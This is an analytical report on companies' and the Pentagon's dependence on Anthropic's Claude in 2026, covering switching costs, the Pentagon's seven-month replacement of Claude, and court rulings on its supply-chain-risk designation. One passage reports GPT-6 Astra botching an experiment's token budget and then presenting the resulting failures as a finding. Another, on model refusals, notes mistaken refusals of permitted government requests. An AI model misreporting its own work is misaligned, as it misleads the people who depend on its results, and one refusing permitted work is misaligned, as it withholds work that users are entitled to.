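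Large bills are also weak evidence of need. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget on Claude early, according to the newsletter *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* (2026), but a company that overspends can often cut back. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). That would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or almost a third of the first-quarter average. The story is second-hand and may be wrong, but if it is true, the client can't have needed most of what it bought.

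Many companies pay more than one provider. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, found that 16% of businesses in Ramp's data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, twice the share a year earlier. If that figure still held in April, nearly half of Anthropic's customers on Ramp were also paying OpenAI. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian (2026) offered two explanations. Engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another, in which case the overlap will last. Or companies may be trying out a second provider before settling on one.

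Neither explanation means that half of these companies have a working backup, since they may use the two models for different jobs. But if Claude failed, their engineers could turn to an already approved supplier, which could save weeks of legal and security review.

Analysts disagree about how hard it is to switch providers. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) calls the cost of switching between Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, "minimal". PitchBook's analysts think Claude Code is hard to replace because companies have built it into their compliance rules and into the automated systems that test and release their software. They expect a lead on benchmarks to fade within a year or so, but they expect switching to remain difficult for longer.

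The disagreement depends partly on who is switching. A programmer working alone can install Codex and continue working the same afternoon. Suppose a bank has 400 automated coding tasks, each with its own instructions, permissions and checks, and needs two days to adapt and retest each one for a new model. That would take 800 working days, or nearly a year's work for four people. A start-up with five such tasks would need ten days. Ramp's description fits the start-up better, while PitchBook's fits the bank.

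Many of Anthropic's customers had no long-term agreement binding them to the company in the first half of 2026, when usage-based charges made up 83% of its revenue. But ITPro reported that providers are pushing for longer contracts, and that customers increasingly keep documents, slides and whole projects inside the AI tool. Jan Karstens, the chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, expects moving this material to become a real problem within one to two years.

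In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two top models for every customer to comply with a government order, which partly tested how dependent companies were on them. Karstens said teams that had planned for losing a supplier "barely noticed", while everyone else had to scramble. His company sells automation and he gave no numbers, but the contrast is plausible.

### What still needs people

A company can cope without a model more easily if its own staff still know how to do the work. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the list of requirements they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

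The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this was still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which a reader without the experiment's settings could easily have believed.

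Epoch repeated the test in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities.

A high rank on a general index therefore doesn't show that a model can do a particular company's work. A company that plans to switch providers has to test the replacement on its own tasks.

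Epoch's result probably somewhat understates how well the models perform across all of its work. Before publishing the October results, the researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task that a model masters, only tasks that models fail will remain. Epoch is also a small research organisation with far less routine paperwork than an insurer.

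A company can become dependent on a model that doesn't replace anyone. Suppose the insurer's lawyers need eight hours to review a complex contract alone, but only two to correct a model's draft. The draft fails Epoch's standard every time, but ten lawyers can now do what used to take forty, and the insurer may never hire the other thirty. If the model disappeared, the insurer's lawyers would still know how to do the work, but it would have only a quarter of the number it needed.

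### Providers depend on a few customers

Anthropic also depends on a few large customers. Two customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025, or roughly $550 million apiece. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer exceeded 10%, ITPro reported, but the top five together made up about a quarter of its $33 billion in revenue. That is about $8 billion, or an average of $1.65 billion each. Anthropic didn't name them. If some are software companies that build Claude into their own products, many more businesses depend on Claude than buy it directly from Anthropic.

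A buyer of that size can ask for lower prices, advance notice of changes or a say in which features come next. A firm that spends $100,000 a year has much less influence. The smaller firm could even suffer if a large customer left, because Anthropic's costs are much less flexible than its income. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), in the New York Times, puts the company's contracts for computing power and other infrastructure at up to $807 billion. Anthropic can cancel some of these, but must pay for others whether or not it uses the capacity. It held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June, so it could survive the loss of a few large accounts. A long fall in demand would be more dangerous, and smaller customers might then face higher prices or worse service.

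The cloud companies have a stronger position than ordinary customers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, supply its computing power, sell its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that the two companies could favour their own models. Amazon and Google collected about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude they sold in 2025, according to the Reuters analysis in Business Standard.

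### Defence contractors join the two markets

Government contracts bring Anthropic little revenue, but the company warned investors that it could lose commercial customers because of how the government views it. One reason is that many contractors sell to both the Pentagon and private buyers, and they may use one model for both kinds of work.

A manufacturer of airliners and military transport aircraft might use Claude to maintain a library of test software that all its engineers share. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and contractors were told to drop Claude. This legal finding lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems and from contractors' work for it. The manufacturer could keep Claude for the airliners only, but it would then need two sets of coding tools, rules about who may use which, and a way to show that the military side doesn't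 rely on anything it shouldn't. Since the test software is shared, using a different model for everything might be cheaper.

Suppose defence contractors provide 6% of Anthropic's revenue, and a third of what they buy is for military work. Anthropic would lose 2% of its revenue if they all stopped using Claude for military work only, and 6% if they all dropped it completely. With these invented numbers, even the smaller loss is more than Anthropic earns from all its government contracts. The true numbers are unknown, and since Anthropic has not named its largest customers, outsiders can't tell whether any of them are defence contractors.

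Commercial disruptions can reach military work in the same way. If the manufacturer's engineers had been using one of the models that Anthropic switched off in June, those working on the transport aircraft would have lost access at the same time as those working on the airliners. The Pentagon's own copy of Claude would not have helped them, because it runs on classified networks and the engineers use the commercial service.

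## What happened when the Pentagon removed Claude?

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on February 27, 2026, after the company and the Pentagon failed to agree on limits to Claude's use. The Pentagon announced on October 5 that it had finished removing Claude. Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia took its place, but US forces used Claude during part of a war before the change was complete. If the announcement is right, the Pentagon took a little over seven months to replace a model it relied on. Officials have published no measurements of how difficult the change was, and many of the people who described it had a reason to make it sound easy or hard.

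### Three deadlines

Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to phase it out, Fortune (2026) reported. That period would have ended on August 27. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove it, which moved the deadline to September 2. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

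Davies signed a second memo on April 2 that restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline to September 29. The two memos were almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable risk, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). A week earlier, a California judge had blocked some of the government's measures against the company. The injunction may well explain the new wording, in which case the lawsuit, not technical difficulty, caused nearly four weeks of the delay.

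The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and US forces kept using Claude. On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic products in use there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On that estimate, replacement in the Iran operations could not have begun before mid-April.

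The Pentagon had started testing other models at the beginning of March. It asked 25 "power users", people in five regional commands who already used AI heavily, to try models from OpenAI and Google on a platform separate from Maven. A senior defense official described the tests in The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) names xAI's Grok as a third candidate. Some of the users had expected to prefer Claude, but they objected less to trying other models than the Pentagon had feared.

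The official gave no scores or rankings, and 25 people is a small group for measuring preferences. If users had no real preference between two models, a given model would still get 15 or more of the 25 votes by chance about one time in five. Users can also prefer a less accurate model if it writes better. To measure accuracy, the Pentagon would have to test the models on tasks with known answers.

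By September 10 about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters, including Vincent. He didn't explain whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. That was 195 days after Trump's order, and at the same average pace the last tenth would have taken about 22 more days:

195 days ÷ 90 × 10 ≈ 22 days

The work would then have ended around October 2, so the Pentagon's announcement three days later is plausible. It would be less plausible if the Pentagon had left the hardest systems until last.

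### What the replacement required

Switching cost is the money, time and lost output involved in replacing one provider with another. There seems to be no public figure for what the Pentagon spent to replace Claude, but staff and contractors described several parts of the switching cost.

Installing another model was probably the easiest part. Once a replacement is approved, installing it on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American. Evidence from civilian agencies also suggests that they can switch models quickly for simple uses. About 100 Treasury Department engineers had been writing code with Claude. They switched to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and began testing Grok. A spokesman quoted in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* said the move "has proceeded easily".

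A fast switch can still leave users with a worse model. The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within about ten days. GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's, according to Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026). A diplomat who asked about a minister appointed in early 2025 would have to supply the minister's name and background, or risk getting an answer about the previous minister.

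Prompts and workflows take longer to replace. A workflow is a series of automated tasks, such as collecting new reports, extracting the place names and drafting a summary. Maven contained several workflows that Palantir had built with Claude Code, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report. Ordinary code that Claude wrote would run just as well without it. But a prompt that reliably gets a table from Claude may get three paragraphs from another model, which makes the next step in the workflow fail. One of Reuters's sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. In the Pentagon's tests, the same prompts drew different responses from different models, and users got better results by adjusting the prompts for each one.

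People outside the Pentagon held some of this knowledge. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, Ma (2026) reports that Michael acknowledged in March that Claude had become "deeply embedded" and that Anthropic's competitors had been less aggressive in sending engineers to work with customers. The new providers therefore had to learn how the military used the models as well as supply them.

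One contractor told Reuters that repeating the security approval for systems that ran on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of RunSafe Security, who had helped the military adopt chatbots, said certifying a new system in place of an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon finished the whole removal in about seven months.

Saunders may have been describing replacing a whole system, whereas the Pentagon mostly kept Maven and changed the model inside it. The Pentagon may also have rushed its reviews because of the deadline and the war. If reviewers cut the tests short, the Pentagon saved months but accepted a higher risk that the new models would fail in ways nobody had checked for. The Pentagon has not disclosed how thoroughly it tested them inside Maven.

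Retraining is hard to measure because experience with one model only partly carries over to another. An employee at the Food and Drug Administration told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training its reviewers to write prompts, and that dropping Claude would "wipe out 18 months of efforts". That was probably an overestimate, since someone who has learned to give a model clear instructions and check its sources can do the same with Gemini. But the reviewers would lose their knowledge of Claude's particular mistakes. Lauren Kahn had the same worry about military staff, and those who had built the most elaborate workflows had the most to lose, according to Scientific American.

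Within three weeks of the order, some staff who had used Claude to search large datasets were doing the work by hand in Microsoft Excel, an official told Reuters, and programmers were frustrated at losing Claude Code. If a search took ten minutes with Claude and three hours in Excel, an analyst who ran two a week would lose 5 hours and 40 minutes each week, or 34 hours over six weeks without a replacement. She would lose nothing if she kept Claude until the replacement worked. Part of the lost output therefore came from giving up Claude too early, which the six-month phase-out was supposed to make unnecessary.

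### Did the change go smoothly?

Officials, contractors and Palantir had seen different parts of the replacement and gave different accounts of it. A BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline drew on former defense officials and on contractors who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI.

| Who spoke, and when | What they said | Reported by | What they were placed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| An IT contractor, March | Claude was the best model, and Grok often answered the same question inconsistently | Military Times | Worked with the military's technology, but spoke before the newer rival models arrived |
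| A senior defense official, May | Users resisted the other models less than expected | The Star | Knew about the tests, but withheld the results |
| Emil Michael, September | Maven had moved "months ago", and its users preferred the newer ChatGPT | Vincent | Spoke as the Pentagon's technology chief, but had also led the talks with Anthropic |
| Former officials and contractors, early October | Staff had still used Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran | MyJoyOnline | Contractors may have seen the work themselves, while former officials probably relied on colleagues |
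| A Pentagon spokesperson, October | The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products | MeriTalk | Gave the official position, without details |
| Shyam Sankar, October | Palantir's customer had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact | Stan | His company runs Maven, but also sells the ability to change models |

Michael said on September 10 that a tenth of the classified work still had to move, so some people were bound to be using Claude after that. The accounts of late September conflict only over Maven. The BBC's sources described Claude as part of Maven and said it was still widely used, but the BBC doesn't say when each of them had last seen Claude in Maven. One had watched a Palantir demonstration earlier in the year.

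Both accounts could be accurate if most Maven users had stopped using Claude by summer but a few teams kept it. Maven's users work in many commands, and a contractor at one headquarters wouldn't necessarily know what the others were doing. If every part of Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier, the BBC's sources were mistaken or were describing Claude's use elsewhere. Sankar's company could resolve this by publishing the date Maven last sent a prompt to Claude.

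Michael's timetable would also mean that Palantir worked quickly. In late May, Bloomberg reported that the military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven. If "months ago" meant at least two months before September 10, most of the change took place in about seven weeks. That is possible with Palantir's own engineers on the project and a provider willing to help, but it would leave little time for testing.

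Sankar is well placed to know which models run in Maven and whether the software broke down during the change, but less able to judge how the change affected people's work. Palantir can't easily tell whether an analyst missed a report that Claude would have found, and it can't see what someone does in Excel outside Maven. His statement that the change had no operational impact is believable if he meant that operations continued, but it is weak evidence that nobody worked more slowly or made worse decisions.

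The users may have preferred ChatGPT partly because they were comparing it with an older Claude model. Michael compared the "newer versions" of ChatGPT with Claude, but he didn't say which version of Claude he meant. If the one in Maven dated from before the dispute, it was at least six months old. He also said the users found Grok much faster than either. Speed matters much more to someone who needs a spot report in two minutes than to someone who will spend an hour checking the answer.

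Sankar said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The people who build applications in Maven choose among them. No single model took over all of Claude's work, which makes it even harder to compare quality before and after the change. The BBC's sources said OpenAI's tools had spread most noticeably in some departments.

Even the end date is uncertain. On November 20 a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and added that it was not using Claude for its supply chain or for things Anthropic refused to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have stopped short of a plain no because Davies had granted exemptions for other work, or because he was leaving room for Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding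 security flaws in software. In May he had called Mythos a separate matter for the whole government. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees had used Mythos throughout the dispute.

### Contractors had to find Claude before they could remove it

Hegseth first announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. But the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). A contractor could therefore keep using Claude in its work for civilian customers.

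Within days, ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had started replacing Claude in their defense work, according to McNamee in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. J2's managing partner said that most of its companies had large defense contracts and interpreted the requirements strictly. A company that earns most of its income from the Pentagon has little reason to risk a contract over a model it can replace. Reuters reported that Lockheed Martin was also expected to remove Anthropic's technology.

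Finding every use of Claude could take larger suppliers more work than replacing it. The Pentagon gave its contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, which had to certify by the 180-day deadline that they had complied. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, quotes an interviewee who predicted a "flurry of waiver requests" and said contractors might struggle to make sure their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

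The orders also moved slowly through the military. The Air Force issued its own instructions only on May 21, seven weeks after Davies's second memo. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. Breaking Defense explained that finding every use is difficult because software companies often build on one another's products, so a customer may not know that an application sends its text to Claude.

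The Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian agency, depended on Anthropic in this way, through two other companies. Its security staff investigated possible cyberattacks with a product from Andesite AI, which accessed Claude through a service run by Amazon Web Services. The department listed this in its public inventory, but a contractor might not learn of such a link until it asked its own suppliers.

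Contractors also had to guess whether the ban would last. Some were deciding whether to switch providers quickly or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it later, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. The second choice could mean keeping the old prompts and maintaining two versions of a product. The courts have not settled whether the ban will last. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider its defeat, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In the meantime, contractors that use Claude in government work risk breaching their contracts, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned.

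### Civilian agencies that waited had less to undo

On March 2, the departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services told staff to stop using Claude, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management, which had still been testing Claude, had already stopped and expected no effect on its work. NASA planned to use the six-month phase-out instead. It was piloting one Claude chatbot and planning another, and it was unclear whether either could easily run on another model.

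The chief information officer of one agency told Reuters that it would "slow-roll" the move away from Claude because the officer expected the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. Some Pentagon staff were also delaying on purpose, partly because they were in the middle of building new workflows with Claude.

The delay helped civilian agencies, though because of a court ruling rather than a settlement. The California court blocked Trump's order on March 26, less than a month after he gave it, and GSA restored Anthropic's products to its platform and purchasing list. Any agency that had spent March rebuilding its tools for another model had made a change that was no longer required.

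HHS had turned Claude off without dismantling the systems that depended on it. It told its divisions to identify those systems and look for alternatives to Claude, but not to make changes yet. When access returned, employees also got back their earlier conversations and data, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'*. HHS still lost about four weeks of use, but it avoided most of the cost of rebuilding.

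The agencies' AI inventories didn't always help them find what to replace. About half of the 20 inventories FedScoop reviewed mentioned Claude or Anthropic, but the Treasury's did not, even though its engineers used Claude Code.

### How much did the Pentagon depend on Claude?

The best evidence that the military depended on Claude is that it kept using the model in combat after Hegseth had called Anthropic a risk to national security. He had strong political reasons to remove it at once. Convenience may explain some of the delay, since the phase-out allowed continued use, but Stanley's estimate suggests that the Pentagon had no replacement ready for the Iran operations.

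Losing Claude suddenly would have been much worse than what happened. Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. If those were the first 38 days of the war, they ended around April 7, before Stanley expected the replacement to begin. Without a language model, staff would have had to read and summarise the intelligence themselves throughout that campaign.

The Pentagon could keep using Claude while replacing it, because Anthropic could not switch off the copies on the classified networks. Amodei also said he wanted to avoid depriving troops of important tools during major combat (Fortune, 2026). The replacement could therefore be orderly, whereas a company whose provider closed its account overnight would lose the old model before it had a new one in place.

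The war makes the seven months difficult to interpret. It gave commanders a reason to keep a familiar model, which would have slowed the change, but it also gave officials a reason to speed up approvals and assign more engineers. The war also changed the analysts' work, so an analyst who produced fewer reports in August than in March may have had a worse model or just fewer targets to write about.

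Politics also affected the pace. Staff had reasons to think the ban might not last. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was not entirely united on Anthropic in early September, and Trump met Amodei twice at the White House later that month. People who expect a reversal have less reason to rebuild their tools, even when rebuilding is easy. Others may have moved too fast, since one official told Reuters that staff complied because nobody wanted to "end their career over this".

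The phase-out also gave the other providers time to improve their models. The contractor who found Grok inconsistent spoke in March, while the users who reportedly preferred ChatGPT were using versions available by September. If the Pentagon had needed to finish in March, it would have had to use the models available then, and more of its users might have agreed with the contractor.

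## Who decides what a model may be used for, the provider or the government?

The Pentagon removed Claude because Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. According to Fox News, the military said it had no interest in either use, but it objected to a supplier setting the limit. As of early December 2026, a provider can refuse the government's terms, and the Pentagon can respond by barring the provider's models from military systems and from contractors' work for the military. The full D.C. Circuit may still decide that the Pentagon misused the law it relied on.

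### Contracts, training and updates

A provider can restrict use through its contracts, by training the model to refuse, or by controlling what goes into the next version.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one but always prohibited both disputed uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The companies that supplied Claude to the military had to accept the policy too. Anthropic can't see what anyone asks the model on a classified network, so it has to trust users there to follow the policy. If an officer broke it, the company would probably find out from a newspaper or a contractor. It could then go to court or stop supplying new models.

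Training restricts how a model can be used even when no one is monitoring it. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains the model on a written "constitution", a set of principles such as respecting privacy and weighing helpfulness against harm. The drawback is that a model receives the text of a request but often no information about the legal authority behind it. An analyst who asks Claude to match phone locations with names might be tracking foreign spies or illegally monitoring a protest.

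Suppose government staff send 10,000 requests and only 10 of them are for a forbidden purpose. The model refuses 90% of the forbidden requests and, by mistake, 1% of the rest:

10 × 90% = 9 forbidden requests refused

9,990 × 1% ≈ 100 permitted requests refused

With these invented numbers, about 11 of every 12 refusals would be mistakes. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 were this kind of problem. A contract can define the permitted uses more precisely than training can, but it can't stop anyone from violating its terms.

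A provider could also train new refusals into its next model. The Pentagon tests each version before installing it, but Justice Department lawyers argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them, Fortune (2026) reported. Even a company whose contract allows every lawful use could therefore deliver a model that refuses some of those uses.

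### Why Anthropic kept two limits

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, for different reasons.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. The company said that "today's frontier AI models" were not dependable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Tests could support or refute this claim, and it could become outdated as models improve. Because Anthropic trained Claude, it is also well placed to know how the model fails.

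Anthropic's case against mass surveillance rested more on rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also raised a technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But engineers have no special authority on how much privacy citizens should have.

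Suppose the Pentagon buys location records for 100 million phones, and an analyst needs ten minutes to work out where one owner lives, works and worships. Doing this for every phone would take 8,000 analysts a year. A language model with enough computing power might do it in days. The purchase could be equally legal in both cases, but until recently most of those people were protected because the labour needed to analyse everyone's records would have cost too much.

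The law leaves a lot of room on both subjects. Warren pointed out in her July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that no statute prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that it regularly acquires huge commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. The main restriction on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite, which requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon could therefore promise to obey the law and still do some of what Anthropic wanted to rule out.

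Anthropic's limits also had a practical weakness, because they were open to interpretation. If someone attacks a US base, for example, an investigator may want to examine the 500 phones that were nearby. People could disagree about whether that counts as "mass surveillance," and the Pentagon did not want to guess how a supplier would answer.

### From a contract dispute to an ultimatum

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic offered to consider exceptions to its limits. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said this would have required the Pentagon to call the company in real time for permission. In the memo he wrote to justify excluding Anthropic, he described the offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The offer made the policy more flexible,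 but Michael had a point about how it would work in practice, because an officer with missiles approaching can't wait for a company to answer the phone.

On January 9, Hegseth made the demand a general rule by ordering an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Relations worsened later that month over a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

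When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

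The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the government require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defense. It is less clear that the government could use it to make a company change its product. Anthropic could have dropped its contract terms by signing a document, but its engineers would have had to train another model, against the company's will, to remove refusals that Claude had learned in training. The Pentagon would then have had to trust the new model.

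Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought the two threats were contradictory because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. The threats are easier to reconcile than she suggests, since a sole supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable. But if the government feared sabotage, it would have been odd to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, because that would have left the model inside military systems.

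*Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that on February 26 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the request "common-sense" and said the military would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. Amodei replied the same day that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". President Trump announced the government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline.

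### What other providers accepted

OpenAI reportedly finalised its own agreement for classified work that same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept. OpenAI says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These terms sound at least as strict as those the Pentagon had just rejected.

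The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's deal because of its wording. The excerpt that OpenAI published on February 28 allowed all lawful purposes but barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit changes whenever Pentagon policy does, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. In an internal memo, Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater", though he was describing a competitor that had just taken his company's place.

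Warren asked Hegseth in July whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any other company wording that it had refused Anthropic. The answers would show whether the dispute was about the limits or about who had written them.

Two documents The Intercept obtained indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said these were drafts that the government had released by mistake, and that the final contract contained no such provision. The drafts therefore don't show what OpenAI agreed to, but they suggest that someone involved in the negotiations understood that permission to use a model is of little use if the model refuses.

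Less is known about Google and xAI. OpenAI's February 27 amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but that is weak evidence of looser terms because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks. The xAI agreement was public by February 23, the day before Hegseth told Amodei that he had other vendors. The only term the Pentagon has disclosed from its May agreements with eight companies is that they allow "lawful operational use".

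OpenAI banned military uses of its models until 2024, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for surveillance or for technologies designed to injure people. A provider can drop a voluntary limit whenever it wants, so someone worried about surveillance would be unwise to rely on one for long.

### The California ruling

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each exclusion in a different court. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled against the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the Pentagon keep risky suppliers out of its national security systems. She also struck down Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government had conceded that no statute authorised that order.

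Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way even without the speech.

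Lin found much of the evidence in the officials' own words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties on social media one day after Amodei's public statement, before officials had prepared the legal justification. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," which he would have been unlikely to write if he had expected sabotage.

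Lin also relied on a filing in which the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude, whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company punishment. This is one of the weaker parts of her reasoning, because Hegseth had told Anthropic that he would designate it if it refused, and Michael's email suggests that a deal was still possible. It seems more likely that accepting the terms on February 26 would have prevented the designation.

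Section 3252 itself was another problem for the government. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at hidden attacks. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract, and the Pentagon could have rejected them and bought another model.

She also found procedural failures. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand, and Hegseth's letters to Congress omitted the legally required discussion of less drastic measures. According to Mondaq, Anthropic won four of its five claims, losing only the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

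Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic in her court could not have forced the Pentagon to put Claude back into Maven.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation fell under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713). On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend it while the case continued. The court weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to a case history. The judges disagreed at the hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", Bloomberg Government reported, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson criticised Hegseth's decision.

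On September 25 Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Henderson dissented. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt or manipulate how it works. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. RedState reported that Katsas went further, calling this manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk.

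The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges could therefore say they did not dispute Lin's conclusion that the company had no bad motive. The statute Lin applied uses the word "adversary", which suggests hostility, while the one the majority applied uses the neutral phrase "any person".

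Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Each side has a good textual argument. If everything on the list had to be malicious, Congress would not have needed to attach "maliciously" to just one item. But if "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, "sabotage" adds nothing, because every saboteur manipulates the product. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind contradict the majority's dictionary definition.

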